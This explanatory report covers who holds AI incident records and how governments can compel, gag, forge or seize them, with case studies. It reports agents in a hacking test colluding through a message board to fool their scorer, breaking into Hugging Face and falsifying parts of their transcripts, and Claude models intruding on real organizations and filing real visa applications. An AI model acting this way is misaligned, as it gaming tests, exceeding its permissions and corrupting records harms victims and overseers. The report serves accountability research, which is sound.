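# Custody of AI incident records under legal compulsion, classification and seizure

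## What incident records are and what a government can do to their holder

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or comes close to it, for instance by breaking into a computer network. An incident record is any log, agent transcript, network trace or signed hardware statement that bears on whether a claimed incident happened and how. AI companies' systems produce most of these records automatically, and the companies keep them on machines they control. The person or body that holds the records, or a share of them, is the custodian. Custody becomes political when a government claims that a company's AI has done something dangerous, because outsiders can seldom check the claim from the damage alone and the government has legal power over the people who hold the records. Most of the leading AI companies have their headquarters in the United States, so a custodian's obligations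 depend mainly on American law.

### What the records contain

Most of the systems at issue are agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, a command line or another company's software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator needs after an agent goes wrong. The main record is the activity log, which holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the user's prompts, any web pages or files the agent read, the model's reasoning transcript, the actions it took, and timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model. The code that passes text between the model and its tools also produces logs. An investigator may also want the change log for that version of the model, the settings needed to rerun the episode, and the tools' responses, including error messages.

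A reasoning transcript, the text a model writes for itself while working out what to do, is the nearest thing to evidence of intent. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's transcript contained its plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But a transcript does not always match the process that produced the action, so an innocent-looking one is not enough to clear a system. Actions and network traces are firmer evidence. A network trace lists which machines connected to each other, when, and how much data passed. Another advantage is that the machine at the other end may have kept a trace too.

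EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that came to light in 2025, shows how little outsiders can establish without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories explained the attack, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's own or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They write that investigators would need detailed logs, reasoning transcripts and the change history of Copilot's defenses to find out.

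### Hashes, commitments, signatures and attestations

Anyone with access to a text file can edit it without leaving a trace, so a log alone is weak evidence to someone who distrusts its custodian. Cryptography partly solves this problem.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a public formula computes from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different fingerprint. If the formula is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same fingerprint.

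A commitment is a hash that the custodian publishes while keeping the record private. When the custodian later produces the record, anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match means that the record has not changed since publication, though it may already have been false then. For a log that keeps growing, the custodian can chain the entries by computing each hash from the previous hash and the new entry, so that h(n) = H(h(n−1), e(n)), where H is the hash formula and e(n) is entry *n*. One published hash then covers every entry up to that point, and removing or altering any of them breaks the match.

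A digital signature uses a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The signer applies a private key to a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A successful check shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not that they believed it or signed it freely.

An attestation is a statement, signed with a key inside a chip, about what software or model that chip was running. The hardware computes a hash of what it loads and signs the hash. The chip's manufacturer has signed a certificate for the chip's key, so a stranger can trace the statement through the chip to the manufacturer and need not trust the machine's owner. However, whoever controls the manufacturer's keys can forge attestations.

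### The worry about staged incidents

Suppose that officials, or a faction among them, stage an AI incident or exaggerate a real one to justify taking control of AI systems. They would have legal power over the records that refute them. People have long suspected governments of such tactics. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that leaders who want to rule by decree can find it irresistible to exploit crises "or to invent them".

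Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, describes a similar scenario involving AI. A head of state cites national security to put all development of the most capable AI under a new government agency. He later has his AI systems carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which is blamed on a foreign power, and he invokes emergency powers. That leader already controls the AI before the attack. The worry about incident records is that a government could blame the AI itself in order to gain control of it.

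Tom Davidson, one of the report's three authors, guessed in a podcast interview (The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*) that there is about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States within 30 years, against perhaps 2% for a coup on existing political trends without AI. That is one researcher's rough guess about coups of every kind, and only some of them would involve a faked AI incident. The 10% also excludes cases where officials might exaggerate an incident for aims well short of a coup.

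Davidson also argues in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that a company boss who plots a takeover has to hide it, whereas a head of state can act openly by claiming a legitimate reason for each step. Such a leader still depends on many people to carry out orders, and those people want a justification they can believe. An incident record matters because it can show that the justification is false. Davidson expects leaders to depend less on people as AI systems replace officials and soldiers. If he is right, a refutation is most useful while leaders still need to persuade people.

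In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein describes a scenario in which a foreign adversary uses AI to attack infrastructure such as the power grid, and the president invokes emergency powers within hours. Classification, the formal decision that information is secret, keeps the details from Congress, the courts and the public. Judges usually defer when the government cites both national security and an emergency, and the president's own AI systems might soon decide what counts as an emergency. The attack in this scenario is real, but people outside the executive branch would have just as much trouble learning the details of a staged one. Rozenshtein lists exceptions to judicial deference, including *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman after he seized the country's steel mills, citing a wartime emergency.

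Events in June 2026 showed how fast a government can act against an AI system on evidence the public cannot see. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to block all foreign nationals from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the country and the company's own foreign staff, so Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specifics about the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards. This is the company's account, and the company had also read a report that it took to be the basis for the order. Amazon's cloud business had apparently alerted officials too, according to public reporting cited in The Cairo Review's *Will Washington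 and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* On June 30 Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls (Fortune, 2026). None of this suggests staging, but the company complied before it contested the order, even though, as The Cairo Review observes, nobody had settled who had the authority to decide.

A bill from the following month would settle it in the executive's favor. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, are behind the bill, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Under the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind of covered incident is a loss-of-control scenario, in which a system outside testing pursues a goal its developer or operator did not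 intend. Read literally, that definition covers a good deal of ordinary misbehavior. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. But the response must be proportionate, the Secretary must report to Congress, and a federal appeals court can review the order. The bill goes no further than shutdown and does not let the government run the company.

Officials seem more likely to exaggerate an incident than to invent one, because there are now real incidents to exaggerate. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), for example, described how OpenAI's models escaped a test environment to hack the AI platform Hugging Face. Officials could also exaggerate without violating any agreed standard. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* notes that no clear threshold exists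 for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Companies have reasons to distort the truth too. A developer whose agents attacked something would like the public to believe the government made it up, and the same incident records would expose that lie.

### An invented example: the power grid

Substations fail across several states one night. By morning the government has announced that an AI company's agents attacked the power grid, and by evening it has taken emergency control of the company. The agents did not attack the grid. The company has activity logs for every job on its machines that night, which would show no such run, along with attestations from the chips and network traces with no connection to any utility. It also published a cryptographic commitment to its logs every hour until officials arrived.

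The government's claim that the company's own systems carried out the attack is harder to refute than to confirm. A single genuine transcript of the attack would confirm it. To refute it, the company needs records from every machine, or officials can say that the attack ran on the ones left out. Complete records can refute the claim, but they could not rule out an attack by a stolen copy of the model running on somebody else's hardware.

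### The four things a government can do to a custodian

A government can make the custodian disclose the records, silence it, make it forge, or take the records away.

Compelled disclosure is a legal order to hand over records or the keys that unlock them, usually through a subpoena or a search warrant. A subpoena orders the recipient to testify or produce documents, and the recipient can ask a court to cancel or narrow it before complying. A search warrant lets officers search a particular place and take particular things, and a judge issues it without first hearing the owner's objections. Disobeying either kind of court order is contempt of court, which a judge can punish with fines or jail, often until the person complies.

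In the power-grid example, disclosing the logs to officials can hurt the company even though it wants people to see them. Giving officials the logs does not make them public. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit under it from freedom-of-information laws. Officials who have read the logs also know which accusations the logs would contradict, and can change those accusations accordingly.

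A government can silence a custodian by issuing a gag order or by classifying the information. A gag order legally bans the custodian from revealing that it received a demand or what the demand covered. Classification carries penalties for disclosure by those bound to protect the information. The grid company could not then announce that it had searched its logs and found nothing, and a strict enough order would also bar it from mentioning the demand.

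Forgery under orders is mostly compelled signing, a legal order to sign software or a statement with a key that others trust. In this case, the order might be to sign a "finding" that the run took place. Outsiders would find the signature valid because the key is real. American law is unsettled on how far such orders are permitted. An emergency takeover would largely avoid this question, since the officials running the company would have its keys.

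In a seizure, officials take the records or the equipment that holds them, whereas a demand for copies leaves the originals in place. A company whose only copy is seized has nothing left to show a court. Emergency control has much the same effect even if no equipment is removed, because the government becomes the custodian. Gags, classification, seizure and destruction are all means of suppression, which is making a record unavailable to the public or to a court.

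### Why tamper evidence does not stop withholding

Commitments work well against one of these moves. If officials insert a false entry into the log for the night of the blackout, the log will no longer match the hash the company published at the time, and anyone who has both can see the mismatch. But this protects only what was recorded up to the last published commitment. A false statement signed next week, reporting that engineers have discovered the attack on a backup system, would not conflict with any earlier hash.

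Commitments do almost nothing against withholding. The public has only a 64-character hash, and nobody can reconstruct the log from it. The hash looks equally random whether the log is clean or full of attacks. People can at least tell that a record exists and that nobody has produced it, which may matter to a skeptical judge or journalist. But honest governments also withhold logs to protect users' privacy, keep an unpatched flaw secret or avoid harming a prosecution. A refusal to publish is therefore weak evidence of a lie, and a company under a gag order cannot say whether the refusal is honest.

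Records that are withheld for long enough may be deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. They also report that some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. If the grid company deleted its logs after 30 days and nobody ordered it to preserve them, officials could wait for the deletion. The published hashes would then refer to files that no longer existed, unless somebody beyond the officials' reach had kept a copy.

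## Who holds the records: companies, victims and invited investigators

An attack usually leaves traces on every computer it passes through, so the company whose AI misbehaved may not be the only custodian. The victim has its own logs, and any service the attacker used along the way may have some too. The best-documented example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Several organizations held part of the record, but OpenAI had most of it and decided how much outsiders could see.

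### How two companies discovered one attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI uses to measure what its models can do. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Many had impossible exercises, and some of those agents looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for each other on Artifactory, a server OpenAI used to supply agents with software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and about 700 that joined the attack. The agents' main aim was apparently to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

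Hugging Face announced a security breach on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI describes what happened next in its technical report of August 2026. On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems. On July 20 OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside account where the agents had been storing files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

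The companies worked out what had happened by comparing records they had kept separately. Agreement between these records is hard to fake because each company collected its evidence before knowing what the other had.

A custodian can evidently hold a record for weeks without realizing what it shows, as OpenAI had with some of the warning signs. On June 27 its staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

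### Who held what

Most of these holders appear in OpenAI's technical report, where the company refers to one of them only as "Organization 1".

| Custodian | Records |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | The agents' transcripts, a copy of the message board, storage from an Artifactory server that it took offline on July 5, and the models themselves |
| Hugging Face | Logs from its own servers, and the datasets and code changes that the agents left on its platform |
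| CrowdStrike, a security firm | Whatever OpenAI gave it to check the main findings |
| JFrog, the developer of Artifactory | Technical details of the flaws that the agents exploited, but presumably no logs, since OpenAI ran the server itself |
| Modal, a cloud provider | Presumably some logs for a customer's container that the agents broke into and used as a relay |
| Organization 1, a storage service | The account where the agents kept files and credentials, and presumably its access logs |

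CrowdStrike worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. Companies often hire forensic firms through outside lawyers because American law may then protect the findings from disclosure in a lawsuit, although courts sometimes reject that protection. A firm hired this way is unlikely to publish anything its client wants to keep private.

Hugging Face's logs were a much better check on OpenAI. Hugging Face had no obvious reason to protect the company that had attacked it, and officials who took control of OpenAI would not automatically control Hugging Face's servers. But a victim's logs mostly show what reached its own systems. Hugging Face's logs could show the commands that ran on its machines and where some of the traffic came from, but not whether somebody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack. A dispute over whether the incident was staged could easily depend on that question, and the evidence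 for it was in the prompts and transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

OpenAI also published less than its victim did. When Hugging Face released a 23-page report in late July, OpenAI had offered seven bullet points (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full report, released on August 26, was almost all text, whereas Hugging Face had included lines of code and evidence from its systems (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues partly filled that gap by finding that all or nearly all of the agents had started with ordinary ExploitGym tasks, and that the instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw.

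OpenAI's cleanup may have destroyed some evidence. OpenAI preserved the storage of the server it took offline on July 5 and the files in the Organization 1 account. But after the July 19 alert, it wiped the compromised machines, reinstalled their software and began rebuilding the affected cluster. Any competent security team would do this, but these steps erase any data that nobody has copied beforehand.

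### The investigators OpenAI invited

Three outsiders did get to read the transcripts. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and was on contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 29 and August 16. By the end they had worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. Their access came with these terms:

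- OpenAI set the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13, and nearly everything the researchers read was from July 7 or later. Agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May, and they broke further into OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The researchers did not investigate either.
- They had seven agreed questions to answer, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The list did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI had investigated it.
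- They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI said it had locked away from its own researchers too.
- OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed thirty raw snippets of the models' reasoning. The researchers' private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased some of the others.
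- METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

The researchers did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and they did not check its claims.

The researchers' most useful work on the problem of withheld records was testing whether OpenAI had given them everything. OpenAI's staff had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, and the researchers had about 285 by their second visit. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and at first the researchers could identify the agent behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 attack messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for every agent that had used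 the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the action that produced them and six more to a likely author.

The test works because the two sets of records overlap. A message an agent writes appears in both its transcript and the board, so removing the transcript leaves a message with no recorded author. The test would not catch a company that had removed matching entries from both sets. The researchers saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but they relied mostly on OpenAI's assurance that there was none. They also could not rule out that agents had altered the board, because OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the server. Custody of a record does not guarantee its accuracy either, since Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts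 examined.

Three people could not read all this in six days, because a single transcript could be as long as a shelf of books. They had AI agents do most of the reading, mostly running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers took a while to notice, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Cotra said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the researchers did not believe the model had deceived them but could not confirm this.

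METR's work depends on AI companies' cooperation, and its researchers did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They admit in a footnote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They nevertheless stand by their conclusions, and they think OpenAI set a strong precedent by letting them in. They state at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to those conclusions.

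Critics thought the terms were far too narrow. They objected to the size of the team, the fixed list of questions and the exclusion of the agents' attacks on OpenAI itself. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent when the company under investigation can redact it and decides whether its authors will ever be given access again.

The complaint about scope is hard to answer because agents gained administrator control of a computing cluster in OpenAI's own cloud on July 19, six days after the period in scope ended, and the public has only OpenAI's account of that. The complaint about independence is also fair, but OpenAI let the researchers publish the limits of their access, which is how outsiders know that the early transcripts covered only 30% of the activity. It also invited the researchers back twice when they reported gaps. Still, air accident investigators can take a flight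 recorder without the airline's consent, so they do not have to worry about being invited back.

METR also came away from the visits with few records. The researchers read the transcripts at OpenAI's offices, and OpenAI did not send even their own half-written draft to their outside accounts until August 1. If the transcripts were lost, the three could testify about what they had read, but they would probably have little to produce beyond their drafts and the published report.

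### When the victim does not notice

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each one, a Claude model had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, which built the test environments, had left them online. The most serious intrusion reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

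The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in late July. The two victims it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to contact the third.

Until Anthropic told these organizations about the intrusion, they could not have contradicted any account of it from the company or a government. They may have had logs of it, but they had no reason to check or keep them. Irregular might have had some of the records, though it was also unaware that its environment was online. In practice, Anthropic was the only holder of the records, and it could have stayed silent.

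Even the company that holds a record can have to search hard to find it. By September Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The search turned up a fourth incident, which took place in January but wasn't found until August. Anthropic still had the transcript seven months later because the incident happened in an internal test. If the model had been working for a customer whose data the company deleted after 30 days, the transcript could have been gone long before anyone looked.

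An outside organization that tests a model on its own systems has its own records. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute did not need Anthropic's transcripts to discover this. Anthropic was also discussing a review by METR on broader terms than OpenAI's, under which METR would have access to all the transcripts and could run the models involved.

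Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the companies. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 of them in its own tests of models that companies had shared with it. Another 21 came from reports that Anthropic publishes alongside its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Every case depended on a company publishing something or giving METR access. METR warns that there may be much worse incidents that companies did not catch or report.

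### Whether employees can be a second channel

If a company hides or misdescribes its records, the people who have read them might speak up. In the Hugging Face investigation, the visiting researchers interviewed nine of OpenAI's researchers in some depth.

In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that all three had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an internal investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

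The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on ensuring that AI systems can still be monitored, and the three wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three also described the official reasons as pretexts, which OpenAI has repeatedly denied.

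Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, partly because OpenAI has not said what information it means. OpenAI may only have been enforcing its confidentiality rules, as most companies do, but if Korbak is right, an employee can lose his job for talking to investigators the company itself invited. Either way, employees now have more reason not to talk to outsiders about an incident. The three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the firings had already discouraged open disagreement.

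They still made their case in public within days, but they wrote mainly about their dismissal and OpenAI's safety commitments. An employee who wanted to prove that a company had lied about an incident would need the transcripts, and taking those would breach confidentiality far more seriously than anything the three describe. Without the transcripts, the public has to decide whether to believe the former employee or the company.

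### What companies should keep and share

In 2025, before any of these incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggested what companies should do about records. They argue that existing incident reports rely too much on public information. As with EchoLeak, that information may not be enough to distinguish between different kinds of cause. The fault may lie in the system itself, such as dangerous training data, or in the agent's surroundings, such as a web page containing hidden instructions. Or the agent may have misunderstood its task.

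They therefore recommend what an incident report should contain. They also recommend what developers, and the companies that deploy their models, should keep and give to investigators on request, including access to the system as well as the logs already described.

By that standard, Wijk and colleagues got much of what they needed, including the models' reasoning and answers from staff. But they could not run the main model, and OpenAI redacted some details of how it had trained and used the model. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, often because the test environment had reset and lost the recent history.

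The transcripts did not show the time of each action either, so the researchers estimated it from moments when an agent checked the clock. When they tested this method on known times, the typical error was about 12 seconds, but an estimate could be hours off where the agent rarely checked the clock. An error that large would make a transcript nearly useless to the company in the power-grid example, which has to show what its agents were doing on one particular night.

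Ezell and colleagues' proposal would leave the records with the company, and investigators would still have to ask for them. On August 3, Wijk and colleagues asked OpenAI for a much broader set of data but said they could go ahead without it if they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that assembling the data would take too long. It offered a nearly complete set of transcripts on August 12, after its own test had confirmed how much was missing. METR had no legal power to insist on either occasion.

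## Reporting duties, preservation demands and subpoenas

METR could only ask OpenAI for data, but governments and courts can order a company to keep its records and hand over copies. This usually happens without secrecy or a raid. The company receives a letter or legal demand, its lawyers negotiate the scope, and it supplies copies while keeping the originals. The questions that matter for custody are then who holds the copies and whether they contain the logs or only the company's description of what happened.

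### State attorneys general

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, state attorneys general, who are their states' chief legal officers, acted before the federal government had any system for reporting incidents. Fifteen of them sent a letter on August 3 demanding the preservation of records. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena on August 24, and California's issued one on October 1.

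A preservation letter is not a court order, but American courts expect anyone who can foresee a lawsuit to keep the relevant evidence, and a company that has heard from 15 attorneys general would struggle to argue that it did not foresee one. Under the federal rules of civil procedure, if a company destroys electronic records to keep them from an opponent, the judge may tell the jury to assume that the records were unfavorable, or may rule against the company. State courts have their own penalties. Company lawyers therefore respond to such a letter by suspending routine deletion, which may be the most useful step anyone takes to save logs that would otherwise be deleted after 30 days. The letter requires almost nothing of the sender, but it leaves the records with the same custodian.

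A subpoena can give a state its own copy of a company's incident records. State consumer-protection laws generally let an attorney general demand documents before filing a lawsuit, though even a cooperative company may negotiate for months over what to produce. Investigators usually keep their copy confidential while they work, so the public learns little until the state sues or publishes its findings.

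A state's copy of an incident record is fairly well protected from the White House. The president cannot fire a state attorney general, and the Supreme Court ruled in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal program. Alabama's attorney general was a Republican and California's a Democrat when they issued their subpoenas, so a president of either party would have trouble persuading both offices to suppress the same record.

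### The court fight over ChatGPT logs

The fullest court test of who controls an AI company's logs came in a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organizations brought similar suits. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and the best evidence was in users' conversations.

On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise version or customers under whose agreements OpenAI stored nothing. OpenAI objected that the order made it break its privacy promises, and some users tried to intervene. Wang denied the users' requests, and District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection on June 26. On October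 9, Wang approved an agreement that ended the duty to save new logs as of September 26, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

The parties then fought over whether OpenAI had to give the logs to the news organizations. The news organizations had asked for 120 million conversations but accepted OpenAI's offer of a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, stripped of identifying details. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and supply only the relevant conversations, because it estimated that more than 99.99% were irrelevant to the case. On November 7, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. She reasoned that even conversations without any copied news articles could bear on OpenAI's fair use defense. She refused to reconsider on December 2, and Stein upheld her order on January 5, 2026.

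Her refusal to let OpenAI do the searching matters for incident records because OpenAI's first search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack missed most of the agents' activity. A court can avoid that problem by ordering the company to hand over everything in a defined set.

Random sampling suits a copyright case, where the question is how often something happens, but it would be nearly useless for a single incident. OpenAI had retained tens of billions of consumer conversations, so the chance that a sample of 20 million included any particular one was at most 0.1%. The company in the power-grid example would have to produce every log from one night, and a judge would have to decide how to protect the customers whose work was in them.

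The case also shows how slowly this route works when a company resists. Almost eight months passed between the first preservation order and Stein's final ruling on the sample. Even then, the logs went to the plaintiffs' side and not to the public, under a protective order, which limits who may see evidence and what they may do with it. Still, private plaintiffs obtained a very large set of AI logs from an unwilling company without help from the executive branch.

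### Federal reporting and the visa applications

The federal government began demanding incident reports in October 2026, after an Anthropic model sent false applications to the State Department. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model's task was to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it there. It filed one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete.

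The State Department had these applications in its system for months, apparently without knowing that an AI had filed them. Anthropic told the department on October 8. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that a department official said the department had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

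Anthropic and the government described these events differently. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) referred to a model submitting "a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have" and judged that all the cases in the report had minimal real-world impact. The White House called the same conduct "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Anthropic also left out the organizations' names and many details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public therefore learned the number and dates of the visa applications from an official. Nothing suggests that either side misstated the facts, but readers would have needed the transcripts to judge whether "fraudulent" was fair.

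The White House statement came from the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up to oversee the most capable AI, which his administration calls super intelligence or SI. They said on October 9 that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and fix any harm, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues note that the leaders did not explain how the government would enforce the rule or what the penalties would be. Stan (2026) reported in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Its leaders instead cited a memorandum of understanding with the companies, and Trump has called his accord with AI executives "morally binding".

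Officials have other ways to apply pressure. The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate* reports that Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that did not cooperate. Anthropic had reason to take the threat seriously because it had switched off two models in June after a government order.

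The same official is building the system that will receive the reports. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, writes that the system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. It adopted its charter on October 15 and has until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. According to the White House, its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

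This arrangement is reasonable if the main danger is a foreign power stealing or hijacking a model, but it is poor for checking the government's own claims. Intelligence and defense officials would be the first people outside the company to learn of an incident, and they would control the government's copy of the report. They also work in the part of government best placed to classify it.

The task force told Anthropic that it expected full transparency to the public and the affected organizations. That went beyond the White House's earlier plan for overseeing advanced models, the final version of which contained no process for reporting incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Officials showed companies the plan at a meeting in early August but did not let them photograph or scan it, so some of those expected to follow it were working largely from memory.

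### Federal advice on keeping evidence

On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published more detailed advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is the electronic intelligence agency, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyze evidence. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. In announcing the document, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organization using such systems to adopt the practices. Notifying the government, which the task force's leaders had called "not optional" on October 9, is thus voluntary in the October 16 document.

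The definition of an "SI control incident" may be the most useful part for a disputed incident. It covers events in which agents take significant *uninstructed* actions that compromise the operator's controls, and excludes those in which the operator, or an attacker using hidden instructions, told the agent to act. A staged attack in which somebody secretly ordered the agents to act would therefore fall outside the definition, but only a custodian that had kept the agents' instructions could show this.

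The document's definition of an incident includes those that never affect anyone outside the company, and it also defines near-misses. If companies kept evidence of both, they would have a record of how their agents normally misbehave, which would help outsiders judge whether an alleged attack was plausible.

One of the technical recommendations could work against the fifth practice. The agencies advise companies to run agents on single-use infrastructure where possible, meaning machines discarded after each job. This limits the damage an agent can do and stops it from leaving files for later agents, as happened at OpenAI. But it also erases local evidence unless the company first copies the logs elsewhere. The agencies also recommend that companies work with independent auditors and set up a channel for victims to report problems. Either measure could give more people access to records,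 or at least knowledge of them.

Standards for evidence are still at an early stage. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (November 2, 2026) lists monitoring, evidence collection and information sharing among the subjects for future work.

### The Defense Production Act

The president already has a much stronger tool for demanding information in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which is best known for letting the government put its orders ahead of a factory's other customers. The Act authorizes the president to obtain information from companies by regulation, subpoena or inspection when he needs it to administer the Act, including to study whether American industry can meet defense needs. Anyone who willfully refuses can be fined up to $10,000 or imprisoned for up to a year.

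President Biden used this power for AI in an executive order of October 30, 2023. The order required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including how they were protecting the model and how it had performed in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Act to compel such reports. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it never finished the rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

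Critics argued that Congress wrote the Act to manage industrial supplies, not to regulate software. The order ended before any court settled the question. A later president could try to use the Act to obtain incident records, with penalties that the task force's statement lacked. However, the Act's power to demand information expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

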